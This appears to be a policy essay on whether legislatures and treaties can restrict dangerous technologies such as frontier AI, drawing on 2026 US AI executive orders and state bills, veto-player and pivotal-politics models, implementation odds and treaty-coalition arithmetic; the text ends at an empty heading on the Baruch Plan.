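# Can political systems restrict dangerous technologies? Veto points, opposing interests and the weakening of policy

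## What the argument claims and what it does not

Governments forbid, cap or license many technologies, from nerve gas to new medicines. But many writers doubt that governments and international bodies will adopt and keep strict limits on a new and profitable technology, even when nearly everyone accepts the danger. They argue that a law or treaty needs the agreement of many people and institutions, and that any of them can stop it. The companies, agencies and states with the most to lose from a strict rule have the motive and the means to resist it. Supporters weaken the rule to get it passed, and exemptions, thin enforcement or repeal weaken it further afterward. They conclude that the resulting limits are too weak, or come too late, to prevent the harm.

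An American episode from the spring of 2026 roughly fits the argument. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find security holes in the world's software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order under which new models would be released only after a safety process, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). (The FDA approves medicines.) Two weeks later officials had a much weaker text ready. Companies could choose to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, Fortune (2026) reported, and both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had indicated support.

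On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of an AI executive order hours before it was due. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had little wish to regulate AI, and that his adviser David Sacks and some technology executives had objected. Semafor named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who persuaded the White House, though PYMNTS noted that Musk publicly disputed pressing for the change. Trump signed a version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. One clause bars reading the order as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

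In under four weeks, the idea went from drug-style approval to an order that disclaims licensing, but this fits the argument only loosely. Hassett was describing something under study. According to Semafor, the May text contained no licensing regime either. Tech Policy Press called that text "nearly identical" to the signed order, though O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, wrote that the extent of the difference was not immediately clear. Most of the weakening, if it was weakening, therefore came before there was a text to sign, and the last-minute lobbying may have changed little beyond the length of the review. Because an executive order needs only one signature, the episode is decent evidence of the pressure opponents can apply but almost none of how hard it is to get many actors to agree. The industry was also split, since two of the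 leading developers wanted the order.

### Restriction, effectiveness, reliability

A technology restriction is a binding rule that forbids, caps, pauses or requires permission for developing or using a technology. Many policies fall short of that, and it helps to rank policies by how much freedom they leave the developer.

A voluntary pledge leaves a company free to build and sell what it likes. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that largely concerned internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A disclosure duty is binding, but a company that reports everything may still build and sell anything. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are laws of this type. In *Policy on the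 AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei groups them together as transparency legislation and explains why his company backed them.

A licence or approval rule is the mildest instrument that counts as a restriction. It counts because the developer must wait for approval. Amodei now wants one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the few companies that train them. He wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a similar power in September. A cap limits a quantity without judging each product. The Kyoto Protocol capped industrial countries' greenhouse-gas emissions, and a ceiling on the computing power used in a single training run would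 be a cap for AI. A ban forbids a technology outright. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. A pause is a ban that ends on a set date or when a condition is met.

The ranking of the instruments is a weak guide to their effect. An agency that approves every applicant restricts less than a tight cap does. One bill can also tighten some rules and loosen others. The Senate draft would have given Washington its blocking power and also preempted (overridden) state AI laws. By these definitions, Hassett's idea was a restriction, but the May draft and the June order were not.

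An effective restriction is strict enough, broad enough and well enough enforced to prevent the harm it targets. A restriction can fail on any one of these counts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If dangerous abilities appear in smaller models, stricter rules for models above that threshold will not help.

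A political system reliably restricts dangerous technologies if it does so with high probability and in time, and how much time it has depends on the danger. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, while AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He runs one of those companies and has a stake in which rules pass, but the mismatch he describes does not depend on his motives. A legislature that always acts within ten years is reliable only against harms that take longer than that to develop.

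### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. A strict restriction needs the consent of many actors.
2. Some of them lose by it and are well organised.
3. Supporters therefore buy consent by weakening the restriction.
4. What passes erodes afterwards.
5. The danger in question calls for strictness, wide coverage and speed.

From these it follows, if it follows, that nobody can rely on politics to deliver effective restriction.

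A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a proposal, and a veto player is a person or body that must agree to any change of policy. A federal bill in the United States has to pass the House and the Senate, then get either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A treaty binds only the states that join it. If the process stalls anywhere, the status quo stays in force, and for a new technology the status quo is usually no restriction. Public support does not guarantee a restriction either. In a September 2026 poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but in December the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas could make it into a final bill.

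A Utah bill is a small example of how little opposition it can take to block a restriction. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill that would only have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House, which had no vote in Utah, then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

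Some of the argument's premises are weaker than others. Weakening a rule is only one way to win consent. Technology companies want a single national standard in place of fifty state ones, so a senator might offer them preemption in exchange for a strict federal rule, and the Senate draft can be read as such a trade. Opponents also sometimes lose. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a defeat for the technology industry. Proposals can also get stronger over time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, Representative Lori Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws.

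The claim that many actors must consent to a policy is also in tension with the claim that policies weaken after they pass. If many actors must agree to change policy, they must also agree to repeal a restriction, so a law that passes ought to be hard to remove. Weakening therefore has to happen mainly by routes that need fewer consents, such as exemptions, reinterpretation or an agency that stops enforcing. Executive orders are easy to undo because a president can rescind one alone, as Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's 2023 order on AI.

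The last premise is about the danger, not politics. Someone who thinks publishing test results is enough can accept all the earlier premises and not worry. Amodei held a similar position around 2023 and 2024, when he judged the risks too ill-defined to justify anything beyond transparency. He now thinks the risks have arrived and disclosure is not enough, which makes the political argument stronger for him without any change in politics.

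A long list of obstacles proves less than it seems to until somebody shows that the obstacles are independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a proposal must pass, be strict enough, come in time and survive, and that each of these has a 70 per cent chance taken by itself. If they are independent, all four happen about 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But they are surely not independent. Concessions that help a bill pass make it less likely to be strict, which lowers the figure, towards zero in the worst case. A wave of public alarm could make all four more likely to happen together, and then the figure could be as high as 70 per cent.

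### How strong a conclusion

"Politics cannot be relied on" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The strongest version of the claim is that effective restriction is impossible. One clear counterexample would refute it, and past failures alone cannot establish it without a mechanism that blocks every attempt. The looser claim that politics can never bind the AI industry already looks false. In November 2026 American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those measures limit buildings, not models, so they are not evidence that politics can contain a dangerous model.

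On a more modest reading, effective restriction sometimes happens, but not often enough or soon enough to plan on. Testing this claim about frequency requires a set of cases chosen without regard to outcome, all involving technologies that were both dangerous and valuable, and a count of how often an adequate rule arrived in time. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock judge past efforts to regulate emerging technologies "far from universally successful" and expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate. That sounds right, but "far from universally successful" could also describe a success rate of one half.

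One well-known version of the argument compares AI with gain-of-function research, experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. This research was often publicly funded and had no large industry behind it. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) argues that if governments could not coordinate on banning it just after Covid had killed many millions of people, they would not coordinate on AI, where the opposing financial interests are enormous and the danger is more abstract. Because this reasons from an easier case to a harder one, it is much stronger than an anecdote alone. A reply in the comments was that governments are big and uneven, and can fail at an easy task while managing a harder one. If so, one failure is some evidence that governments would not coordinate on AI, but it is far from conclusive.

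On the comparative reading, the argument claims that politics is less reliable than alternatives such as restraint by companies, technical safety work or better defences. A commenter defending Soares described his view as roughly that the best governments are further from what the problem demands than the best corporations are. Evidence about governments alone cannot support this claim. If politics works one time in ten and corporate restraint one time in twenty, politics is still more reliable. Some alternatives also depend on politics, since a law that makes companies document their safety tests has to get past the same legislators, as Fiefia found.

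### Three claims that travel with it

Writers often mix the political argument with other reasons for doubting restriction. If every legislature and every state sincerely agreed tomorrow to a strict rule, the political argument would no longer apply, but the other reasons still could.

The claim that nobody can verify compliance would hold for as long as anyone had reason to suspect cheating. Verification does affect politics, because states hesitate to sign agreements they cannot check. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir says the flaw in a conditional pause on frontier AI is "not moral but political", mainly because Washington could not confirm that Beijing was honouring a freeze. Good inspection would remove a large part of his political objection.

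The claim that restriction is undesirable would also survive, and people who make it sometimes fear that political systems will impose it. Two days after Hassett's remark, Lyons (2026) had reason to argue against mandatory vetting because he thought it might happen. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, he wrote that it would do little for security and would do much harm to innovation and competition.

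A separate claim is that nobody can stop the technology at all. Amir also relies on this when he says that knowledge, once spread, "cannot be uninvented". In its strongest form, this claim makes the political argument redundant, since even a perfectly willing government would fail. Winter and Bullock list a weaker form, that strict rules push development into countries with less oversight, among the objections to precaution. This objection concerns which countries a rule covers, and states could answer it by joining the same rule, which again depends on politics.

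### Koonin's paper

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, shows how these claims combine in practice. Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues against trying to constrain frontier AI. He distinguishes the use of AI, in hiring or medicine for instance, from the development of more capable models. He accepts that governments can regulate use and are already doing so, but he has three objections to regulating development.

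His first argument is about verification. Nuclear programmes need enrichment plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. He argues that training an AI model leaves nothing comparable, because the chips are on general sale and the finished model is a file. His second argument is that states act out of self-interest and keep agreements only while compliance requires little sacrifice. Finally, he argues that AI's benefits in medicine, farming and education give so many people a stake in it that no government could hold back development for long.

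Only the self-interest and benefits arguments are political. Both are versions of the claims about organised losers and erosion, the first applied to states and the second to domestic politics. Verification is a technical problem that makes the self-interest problem worse. Koonin also thinks that no single country can control what capabilities exist, and that slowing Western developers alone would be "strategic abdication". The first is close to saying that nobody can stop the technology, and the second is a judgement that restriction would be undesirable. A reader can reject several of these claims and keep the rest. For example, someone who believed that inspectors could monitor large data centres would have an answer to the verification problem and part of an answer on self-interest, but none on benefits.

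His premises about who develops AI are in tension. Early on he says that a small number of private companies dominate frontier development. Later he writes that there are thousands of developers around the world, and that a determined one needs only a credit card and a cloud account. Both claims may be true of different models. But a rule aimed at the frontier needs the consent and compliance of far fewer actors than a rule aimed at everyone with a cloud account, so the political argument is much weaker if the danger remains confined to those few companies.

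Koonin's conclusion is also stronger for some policies than for others. He calls a comprehensive treaty "futile" and long-lasting domestic limits on development "probably unsustainable". He thinks narrow prohibitions, such as one on AI systems built to design biological weapons, might attract real compliance, and he denies that governance as a whole is impossible. The historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper that Koonin cites, thinks the race between the superpowers is dangerous enough to warrant a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control.

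## Veto points in national lawmaking

The political scientist George Tsebelis formalized the claim that a strict restriction needs many people's consent. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he set out to compare countries by their capacity to change policy. In his account, constitutions create some veto players, such as the American president, House and Senate. Others are parties in a governing coalition, whose partners cannot legislate without them.

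In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) bases his theory on the winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Suppose a scale of strictness for some technology runs from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a ban), with existing law at 10. Each player has a favourite point and will accept any bill closer to that point than existing law is. A player who wants 30 is 20 points from existing law and so accepts anything between 10 and 50. A player who wants 60 accepts anything stricter than 10. If only these two must agree, the winset runs from 10 to 50.

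If a player who wants 20 is added, the winset ends at 30, because beyond that the new player would rather keep existing law. A new player can never enlarge the winset, since each one adds a condition that a bill must meet. Moving the players further apart also shrinks it. If the new player wants 12, the winset ends at 14, and if the new player wants 10, no bill can pass.

Adding a veto player does not always make policy harder to change. Suppose current policy is at 10 on a scale and one veto player prefers 20. That player accepts any policy between 10 and 30. A second player who prefers 25 accepts anything between 10 and 40, and so blocks nothing that the first would accept. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule. It means that a second chamber can have a full veto and still make no difference to policy. A count of the committees, chambers and officials that a bill must get past can therefore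 overstate how hard the bill is to pass if some of them want similar things.

The unity of each player also matters. A chamber that votes by majority is harder to win over when its members think alike, because a divided chamber contains several possible majorities and a proposer needs only one of them. Whoever can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer can choose the point in the winset they like best, which gives them great power if the winset is wide but almost none if it is narrow.

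Tsebelis tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with many veto players passed significant laws less often than countries with one or few, particularly when the veto players' positions were far apart, but they passed more laws overall. A legislature that passes many AI bills may therefore still be unable to pass a strict one. The test did not cover the United States, which has a president, but Tsebelis classes it with Italy as a country with many veto players, and Britain and Greece as countries with one. He argues that having many veto players with distant positions is enough to keep policy where it is, but that a country with few may or may not change its policy.

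Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, raises three difficulties: deciding who counts as a veto player, whether different kinds of veto player are equivalent, and what each of them wants. The last seems the most serious for forecasting, because analysts may be tempted to infer a player's preferences from the outcome they are trying to explain. Some cases also do not fit the expectation that more veto points make reform harder. *Veto Points Revisited* compares two attempts at market reforms in health care. Slovakia's government carried out radical changes fairly smoothly between 2002 and 2004, although the opposition had more chances to stop them. Hungary's government failed between 2006 and 2008, even though its opponents had very few such chances.

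Tsebelis also leaves out side payments. A player who gets a promise on some other matter may accept a bill they like less than existing law. Tsebelis concedes that if such trades count, almost any outcome becomes possible. This is a large omission for AI, where senators have discussed a strict federal rule and preemption of state laws in the same bill. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) uses ten pieces of environmental legislation to examine how coupling a measure with other legislation, or phasing it in, can spread its costs and benefits and so change its chances of adoption.

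### Veto points and interest groups

Ellen Immergut developed the idea of veto points in her work on health care. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) asked why some West European governments had managed to "socialize" medicine when doctors supposedly had a veto over health policy everywhere. She wrote in a later chapter that policymakers in different countries considered quite similar proposals. Doctors tended to see national health insurance as a threat to their independence, but the results differed between countries. She attributed the difference to where each political system lets opponents stop a decision. In Switzerland, for example, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already passed.

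On this view, a group can block a law only where the rules include a stage at which the law can be stopped and the people in charge of that stage are open to persuasion. The claim that the technology industry can block regulation is therefore incomplete until someone identifies the committee, chamber or official that would do the blocking. The same companies with the same lobbyists could succeed in one country and fail in another.

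### A worked example from Congress

In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to the US Congress. He argued that the vote that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto matters more than the one that completes a simple majority. A filibuster is a senator's refusal to let debate end, and ending one takes 60 of the 100 senators. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators if all of them vote.

A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes US lawmaking as a fixed sequence of moves. The median legislator proposes a bill or leaves the law unchanged. The 60th senator then decides whether the bill can proceed. If it reaches the president, he or she signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

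This example uses the same scale, again with existing law at 10, and leaves out the House for simplicity. The senators are ordered from most to least supportive of strict rules. The positions below are invented.

| Who | Wants | Accepts bills from 10 up to |
|---|---|---|
| President | 20 | 30 |
| 67th senator (needed to override a veto) | 25 | 40 |
| 60th senator (needed to end a filibuster) | 30 | 50 |
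| Majority | 60 | 100 |

A bill becomes law if the 60th senator lets it through and either the president signs it or the 67th senator votes to override a veto. The president will sign nothing above 30, but the 67th senator will accept up to 40. The strictest bill that can pass is therefore at 40, or slightly below so that the 67th senator gains something from it. The majority wants 60 but passes a bill at about 40 over the president's veto.

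If existing law is already between 25 and 60, the president and the 67th senator both think it is strict enough, so a veto of any stricter bill will stand. The majority wants 60, so it will not vote for anything looser. Neither kind of bill passes, and political scientists call this range the gridlock interval.

The range of policies that Congress cannot change can be even wider. A University of Georgia lecture on the model shows filibuster and veto pivots on both sides of the middle legislator, because senators who favor strict rules can filibuster too. If 41 senators want a strictness of 75 or more, they can block changes to a law at 70 even though the majority would prefer 60.

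Removing one obstacle may achieve little. If the Senate abolished the filibuster and the president still wanted 20, the strictest bill that could pass would still be 40, because the 67th senator, whose vote is needed to override a veto, would accept nothing stricter. If a new president wanted 40 and the filibuster stayed, the limit would rise only to 50, the strictest bill the 60th senator would accept. With both changes, the majority would get its 60. This is one reason Krehbiel expects gridlock even when the same party controls Congress and the presidency.

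A weak first law can also make a strict one harder to pass. The limit in this example is 50 with no existing law, 40 with a law at 10, and 30 with a law at 20. Each small tightening brings policy closer to what the 67th senator wants, which leaves that senator with less reason to accept the next bill. People who favour strict AI rules might therefore worry about modest laws as well as failed bills. But this result assumes that preferences don't change. A first law can also create an agency, evidence and a group of people with a stake in going further, and any of these might change the 67th senator's position.

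Krehbiel's model also assumes that all policies lie on a single line, that parties play no part, and that the game is played only once, according to the notes on his book at adambrown.info. Statistical tests of the model have had mixed results, and the filibuster seems to explain little about lawmaking before the 1970s. The single line is probably the worst of these assumptions for AI, since Congress is arguing about which level of government should make the rules as well as how strict they should be. Senators also use the filibuster to bargain. According to LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock*, they do so to make a majority moderate its bill, or to block the bill until they get a vote on something else. Senate Democrats repeatedly blocked bills in the late 1990s to get votes on campaign finance reform. Blocking an AI bill may therefore start a negotiation.

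### Seventy clearances

In their 1973 book *Implementation*, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky examined what happens after a law has passed. They studied a federal programme in Oakland, California, and counted how many separate agreements, or clearances, it needed before it could go ahead. If a programme needs 70 clearances and each is 99 per cent likely, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 70 is about half (0.99 to the 70th power is 0.49). If each is 95 per cent likely, the chance is about 3 per cent. At 95 per cent, even 14 clearances reduce it to just under half. A review on the Contemporary Thinkers page for *Implementation* concludes that readers will wonder how any programme succeeds, and no longer why programmes fail.

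Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the clearances are not independent and that people pushing a programme do not take a single shot at each. They can try again. If each of the 70 clearances allows two independent attempts at 95 per cent, the odds of getting them all rise from 3 per cent to about 84. Supporters can also bundle clearances together, and seven packages at 95 per cent each succeed about 70 per cent of the time. Or they can start a bandwagon. If the first ten clearances are 95 per cent likely and the other 60 become 99.9 per cent likely once those ten are in hand, the total is about 56 per cent. (The tactics are Bowen's, while the numbers here only illustrate them.)

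Bowen's list also includes reducing the policy, which for a restriction means weakening it. This raises the odds of success because passing a weaker restriction then counts as success. Persistence can also fail, because a bill that is defeated this session may have to wait for the next, and a restriction that passes on the third attempt may be too late.

In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities that people put into Pressman and Wildavsky's model, and thought it fitted only one special case of how governments carry out programmes. The effect of clearances also depends on who needs them. Officials in Oakland needed them to get something done, whereas a developer under a licensing rule for frontier AI would need them to release a model, so each extra reviewer would make release less likely. The same arithmetic would work against the government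 while it was setting up the licensing agency, and against developers after that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger jefftk (2016) quotes his explanation in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. People judge each stage by how things look today instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have succeeded. They forget that there may be another route to the same result. They also tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look nearly impossible.

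Yudkowsky's example was Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump faced "six stages of doom" in the race for the 2016 Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump less than a 2 per cent chance overall, but he won. Surviving one stage makes surviving the next more likely, and the same applies to legislation. If a strict AI bill has passed the House, something has happened to make such bills passable, perhaps an accident or a change of mind among the companies, so its odds in the Senate are better than they seemed beforehand.

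jefftk, whose own estimate of the chances of cryonics Yudkowsky had called "egregious", defended the method. He had used conditional probabilities, he wrote, and businesses routinely estimate sales this way with decent results. Breaking a plan into steps also guards against the usual overoptimism about plans. The two positions are compatible. Multiplying is correct if the probabilities are the right ones, and for a bill in Congress nobody has a good way to get them. The arithmetic is better at showing that a long process can fail without any single villain than at putting a number on failure.

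### Three episodes in American AI policy

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The freeze's backers had used this bill to avoid the filibuster, but they still lost. States could already regulate AI, so the people who wanted less regulation had to change the status quo. Their defeat fits the view that change is hard for whoever wants it. But the vote is poor evidence about pivots, which matter when a determined minority can stop a majority. Only one senator voted to keep the freeze, although some others may have joined the winning side once the result was clear.

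The White House then chose a route with fewer vetoes. In December 2025, as Broadband Breakfast recounts, Executive Order 14365 gave a Justice Department task force the job of contesting state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make one expensive to keep. In the House, opponents of state regulation followed Bowen's advice and tried again with a smaller request. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act revived the freeze at three years instead of ten, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it in June 2026.

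Utah's HB 286, a transparency bill, would have applied to few companies. It covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to report safety incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter of 12 February 2026.

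If the letter worked, it did so by changing what Utah legislators wanted, which is why preferences are so hard to determine in advance. The evidence that it worked is mostly the sequence of events, and bills fail in second chambers for many reasons. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, Broadband Breakfast reports, and will now sit in the chamber where his bill died. Primary voters consider many issues besides AI, but opposing a president of his own party on the subject clearly did not end his career.

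The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill, SB 5, at a committee hearing in March 2026. After the legislature passed the bill, the association wrote to Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to ask for a veto, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed the bill.

Immergut's question of who controls each veto point helps to compare the two states. In Utah the objection went from a Republican White House to a Republican legislative leader. In Connecticut it went from a trade group to a Democratic governor, who owed the group less than the Utah leader owed the White House. Party ties may explain the different results, but this is a guess, because there are only two cases and they differ in many other ways. Neither the Senate's freeze nor the Utah bill would have banned, capped or licensed frontier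 models. Both are evidence about how veto points affect AI bills in general, and a bill that seriously threatened the companies' business would draw heavier opposition than a duty to publish safety plans.

### Protection, rival venues and agencies

Tsebelis takes no side on whether it is good for policy to be hard to change. People who like existing law will want many veto players and people who dislike it will want few, so supporters of a restriction will want few until it passes and many afterward. In the worked example, a law that passed at 40 would sit inside the gridlock interval, and a later president who wanted 0 could not get a repeal past a majority that wanted 60. Even if the majority moved to 30, 41 senators who wanted 45 or more could filibuster the repeal. Veto points protect a restriction only after it has passed, and they do not stop it from being weakened in less visible ways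 that need no vote.

Legislators can also choose what happens when they fail to agree. Tsebelis notes that his winset compares policies with the default outcome, which is usually but not always the status quo. Suppose a law allowed training runs above a certain size only until a fixed date, after which permission lapsed unless Congress renewed it. Developers would then need to get a renewal past every veto point. The clause itself would first have to pass the existing veto points, and the developers' allies would surely notice it. Still, legislators seem more likely to accept a distant deadline than an immediate ban.

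The states offer another way around a stuck Congress. Tsebelis counts federalism as a source of extra veto players in national lawmaking, usually through a second chamber that represents the states. But a federation also lets people whose proposal fails in one capital try again in another. The trade group that opposed SB 5 counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. If each of the 50 states had a 10 per cent chance of passing a strict law on frontier AI, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one state would pass such a law would be more than 99 per cent.

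That calculation reverses the multiple-stage fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a long list of alternative routes, each slightly overestimated, can make almost anything look certain. The states are not independent either, because the same White House and the same trade groups can write to all of them. One state's law may be enough if frontier developers are based there or cannot afford to stop selling there, but otherwise it may achieve very little. Congress can also override all the states at once, as the FRONTIER Act originally proposed to do for rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

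Some states let citizens put a law on the ballot themselves. Tsebelis points out that when the same people both call the vote and write the question, the legislature's vetoes disappear.

Executive agencies need fewer approvals to act than legislatures do, and Tsebelis expects them to have the most freedom where the legislature is stuck. In the worked example, if existing law is at 30 and an agency reinterprets it to mean 55, Congress cannot reverse the change because the majority prefers 55 to anything looser. The agency still needs a statute that it can plausibly stretch, and the courts can reject its reading. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted many evictions across the United States under an old public health law, without waiting for Congress. The Supreme Court ended the policy in August 2021. Officials can also use this freedom to weaken rules. Under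 a different president, the agency could reinterpret the law from 55 down to 26, and the president and the 67th senator would then block any bill to tighten it again.

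## Why agreements between states are hard to reach and often weak

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, whereas a law also binds the people who voted against it. Each state is therefore a veto player over its own membership, but usually not over the treaty itself, because the others can go ahead without it. As a result, negotiators often have to trade depth (how much an agreement demands of its members) against participation (how many states join).

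Suppose there is no international rule yet, so the status quo is 0 on the scale of strictness used above. A state that wants 15 will accept any treaty up to 30, while a state that wants 60 will accept any treaty. The first state would reject a treaty at 60. Both would accept one at 30, but it is half as strict as the second state wants.

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described this problem in a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. Under his "law of the least ambitious programme", if every significant party must agree and they judge a measure only on its merits, they will agree to no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. States that want a stricter rule can therefore try to do without the reluctant party, or they can attach something else to the measure, such as money or a threat.

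A treaty can also fail at home after negotiators have agreed to it. An American president can sign a treaty, but ratifying it requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

### What high compliance shows

States keep most of the treaties they join. In the 1990s, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that violations usually result from vague wording or a lack of money or skill, so advice and discussion work better than punishment.

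In their 1996 article *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom agreed that compliance was generally good but argued that this is often because treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A treaty in which landlocked states promise not to build aircraft carriers would have perfect compliance and no effect. States also tend to join treaties they expect to keep. Deeper agreements increase the gain from cheating, so members need a stronger threat of punishment to enforce them.

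Shallow treaties and deep, well-enforced ones can both have high compliance, so the compliance rate doesn't show which kind a treaty is. Judging a treaty's depth means estimating what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. A shallow treaty may still be worth having if its members tighten it later, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer.

### A model of joining and leaving

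The economist Scott Barrett asked in a 1994 paper how many countries would stay in an agreement if nobody could force them to. A simple version of his model has N identical countries. Each unit of restraint by any country gives every country a benefit of b. Restraint of q has a cost of cq²/2 to the country that undertakes it, so its marginal cost is cq.

A country acting alone increases its restraint, q, until the marginal cost, cq, equals its own marginal benefit, b, so q = b/c. Members of a coalition of k countries maximise their joint gain, so each counts the benefit to all k members and chooses q = kb/c.

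If one of the k members leaves, total restraint falls for two reasons. The leaver cuts its own restraint from kb/c to b/c, a drop of (k − 1)b/c. Each of the k − 1 remaining members now takes one fewer country's benefits into account and cuts its restraint by b/c, which together makes another drop of (k − 1)b/c. The leaver gets a benefit of b from each unit of total restraint, so it loses 2(k − 1)b²/c in benefits.

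But by leaving, the country saves the difference between the cost of restraint at kb/c and the cost at b/c, which is (k² − 1)b²/2c, or (k − 1)(k + 1)b²/2c. Dividing the loss and the saving by (k − 1)b²/c gives 2 and (k + 1)/2. The country stays if (k + 1)/2 is no more than 2, which means k is no more than 3, whatever the values of b and c.

The table sets b and c to 1.

| Coalition size | Restraint by each member | Cost saved by leaving | Benefit lost by leaving | Result |
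|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Stays |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 4 | 7.5 | 6 | Leaves |
| 10 | 10 | 49.5 | 18 | Leaves |

A member's cost of belonging to a coalition grows with the square of the coalition's size, while the benefit it would lose by leaving grows only in proportion to that size. In a large coalition, each member would therefore do better to leave and benefit from the others' restraint.

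In this model, 195 countries without an agreement produce total restraint of 195. A stable coalition of three raises the total to 201, about 3 per cent more, whereas cooperation among all 195 would raise it to 38,025. If only three countries matter, a stable coalition of three raises the total from 3 to 9, the most that full cooperation could achieve. The model therefore makes a deal among two or three powers look feasible, even though it makes a climate treaty look hopeless.

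Only a few countries train the most capable AI models, so the small-number version seems closer to the truth for now, though that may change. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

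The model also leaves out rivalry. It assumes that a country loses the same amount by holding back whatever other countries do. If AI brings military power, holding back harms a country more when a rival keeps developing it and less when the rival stops too. A mutual deal is then more attractive than the model suggests, but secret cheating is also more rewarding. The model further assumes that everyone can see who has left the agreement.

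Sanctions can hold a larger coalition together. With b and c at 1, a country that leaves a coalition of ten gains 31.5 (49.5 less 18), so a penalty above 31.5 would keep it in. A coalition of all 195 countries would need a penalty above 18,624, which is almost as much as each member gains from full cooperation. Members must also be willing to carry out the threat, and sanctions usually hurt those who impose them.

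Paying a country to join an agreement works only if the countries making the payment are committed to staying, or if they care about the problem so much more than others do that they would stay anyway. If three members would together gain 7.5 from a fourth country joining, and the fourth would lose 1.5, the three could pay it to join and still be much better off. But once there are four members, each of the original three would do better to leave.

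A treaty can also say that it takes effect only if enough states join. If one exit would end the whole agreement, hardly any state would leave. But the remaining members would usually rather keep a slightly smaller agreement than scrap it, and a state thinking of leaving knows that.

### The Baruch Plan

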